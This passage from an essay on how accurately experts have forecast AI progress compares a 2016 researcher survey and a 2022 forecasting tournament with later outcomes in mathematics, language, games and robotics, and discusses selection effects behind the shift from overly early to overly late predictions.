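- 1 task at 90 percent that it could do, winning at poker: 0.01

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of about 0.21. A forecast of 50 percent for every task would have scored 0.25. Most of the researchers' error came from six tasks they had thought computers were unlikely to do so soon. These were answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, writing Python, explaining a program's moves in a game, transcribing speech, and creating video of a scene from a new angle.

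Levermore also tested whether shifting all the dates would have improved the score. It would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. So overall, their forecasts were not much too early or too late.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 would come true, but not which ten, could have given each a 31 percent chance and also scored about 0.21. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since nobody knew the total in 2016 and rounding their forecasts down made them less precise. Levermore also had to use judgment in deciding which tasks had been met, and he put the number anywhere from 7 to 15.

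### Text and mathematics against games and robots

Two errors nearly cancel out in the overall score. The next table sorts the 32 tasks by kind. The expected numbers for 2023 are sums of the probabilities Levermore used. He rounded these down, so they total less than his own estimate of nine. The expected numbers for 2026 are sums of the ten-year probabilities from the researchers who answered the second form of the question. The last column is a cautious count that leaves out tasks where the evidence is disputed or nobody has run a proper test.

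| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by Feb. 2023 | Met by Feb. 2023 | Expected by mid-2026 | Clearly met by Dec. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code, mathematics and science | 15 | 2.3 | 6 | 4.7 | 9 |
| Images, speech and music | 7 | 1.1 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Games and physical work | 10 | 3.4 | 1 | 5.0 | 2 |
| All | 32 | about 7 | 10 | about 13 | 14 |

Researchers expected slower progress on text, code and mathematics than occurred, and faster progress on games and robots. Computers can now do three tasks in the first group that Levermore counted as unmet. Language models translate at least as well as an untrained bilingual person for most widely used languages. They can also write a high school history essay that earns a high mark, and GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam in 2023.

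The third is the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The researchers' median forecast was an even chance of AI matching the best entrants within 35 years, by 2051, and those asked about the next ten years put the chance at 5 percent. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student got 90. The score was self-reported, and the problems had been public for almost a year. But a system from the company Axiom then solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, with proofs in Lean, about 25 years earlier than the median forecast.

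The researchers gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals within 50 years, by 2066. Grace and colleagues got a slightly earlier figure, 43 years, by combining both forms of the question. AI systems proved theorems of that quality in 2026, but the survey also required them to come up with the theorems themselves, and people had posed the best-known problems the systems solved. The table therefore doesn't count this task, although 2066 now looks decades too late.

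Physical tasks went differently. The researchers gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by late 2021, but five years later no robot is known to have done so. No robot is known to be able to assemble any given Lego set from its instructions either. Running is the exception. In April 2026 a humanlike robot from the Chinese company Honor finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover five kilometers in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has on the road. The researchers had given this an even chance within ten years, so their date was almost exactly right.

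The results for games probably make AI look worse than it is. DeepMind's StarCraft program reached grandmaster level in 2019 without beating the very best players, and the company then moved on to other work. Nobody knows whether a laboratory could now beat those players within a year, which is what the survey asked. Scorers also disagree about whether AI has beaten people at all Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts this as achieved in 2020, while Levermore does not.

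Zhang and colleagues had repeated part of the survey in late 2019 with a new group of researchers. The new group gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the new question was stricter, requiring that somebody actually do the task in public. The date for the Putnam competition moved 29 years closer, and that for a bestselling novel 25 years closer. Three years before ChatGPT appeared, some researchers had evidently noticed how fast language models were improving.

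Yet in January 2022 the original forecasts still looked slightly too optimistic. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the 2016 group had expected AI to do about four of the tasks by then, and it had done two. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results up to that date gave no reason to think that researchers were underestimating AI.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

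Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH (a set of contest problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
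| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the people with the best general forecasting records gave a probability of 2.3 percent. That forecast has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The subject experts' forecast of 8.6 percent scores about 0.84. Both groups were badly wrong, though the experts were closer.

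Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the educated public. Some of their mistakes also ran in the opposite direction, as they were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

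Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules had an advantage, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. In 2017, Grace and colleagues had cited a similar finding about politics, from a long-term study in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

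Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't.

### Checks made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun regularly asking a panel of AI experts and superforecasters the same kinds of questions. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Most of the questions are still open, so this is weaker evidence than the tournament, but it shows the same error after three years in which everybody had seen what language models could do.

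Another check found an error in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the organization behind it, the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a step the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 37 months.

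The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, as Kurzweil did, but it concluded that its forecasts had been too early, so self-interest is less likely to have biased the result. The result covers only nine months. It also shows that progress can be faster than most experts expect but still slower than the boldest forecasters expect.

Researchers have brought forward their dates for human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe two large surveys, taken a year apart, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between the surveys, to 2047. Such a large change in one year suggests that many researchers thought they had been too cautious. The new date could still be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues note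 that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how reliable its methods are.

### Has the error changed direction?

From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the best-known forecasts predicted success too early. Since 2022, the most striking errors have been forecasts that predicted it too late, such as those for the Olympiad and the Putnam competition. Three kinds of selection could make this change look bigger than it is.

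Timing affects which errors people can find. Simon predicted success at chess within ten years, so by 1970 a critic could show that he had been too early, but nobody could yet show that a forecast of 2050 was wrong. Today, people can show that a forecast of 2051 was wrong only if the event has already happened. Suppose researchers give each of 20 hard tasks a 5 percent chance of being mastered by AI within ten years and an even chance within 35. If those probabilities are exactly right, AI will still master about one of the 20 in the first decade. Someone who writes about that task alone will report an error of at least 25 years, even though the researchers made no mistake.

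The 2016 survey allows a fairer test, because its full list of tasks is public. Only two tasks were given a 5 percent chance, the Putnam competition and the theorems. AI has mastered one and come close on the other, which would be surprising if 5 percent had been about right. Both are mathematics, however, so they count as little more than one surprise. The four AI outcomes in the tournament were also related. They all depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning, so anyone who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times.

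The choice of questions also matters. Organizers like questions with a clear answer, so they often ask about benchmarks. AI companies work hard to raise their scores on the famous ones, so forecasts about test scores may predict progress later than it happens, even when forecasts about ordinary work do not. Two forecasts about work, that radiologists would soon be unnecessary and that AI would write nearly all code within a year, were too early.

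Publicity has a similar effect. Writers collected the promises of optimists when AI was disappointing, and now that it is advancing quickly, they collect the remarks of people who said "never." The 1972 poll shows that both kinds of forecaster existed all along.

Selection doesn't explain everything, because the tournament fixed its questions in 2022, before anybody knew the answers, and its forecasts about AI were still much too low. AI has clearly done nine of the 2016 survey's 15 tasks in text, code, mathematics and science, when the researchers expected fewer than five. For this kind of work, forecasts have probably gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. For robots they mostly haven't, and for human-level AI nobody can calculate an error until it arrives or the dates pass. If a forecaster in 2016 had learned from the 1960s to add ten years to every date, the forecast for folding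 laundry would have improved, but the one for the Putnam competition would have been even worse.
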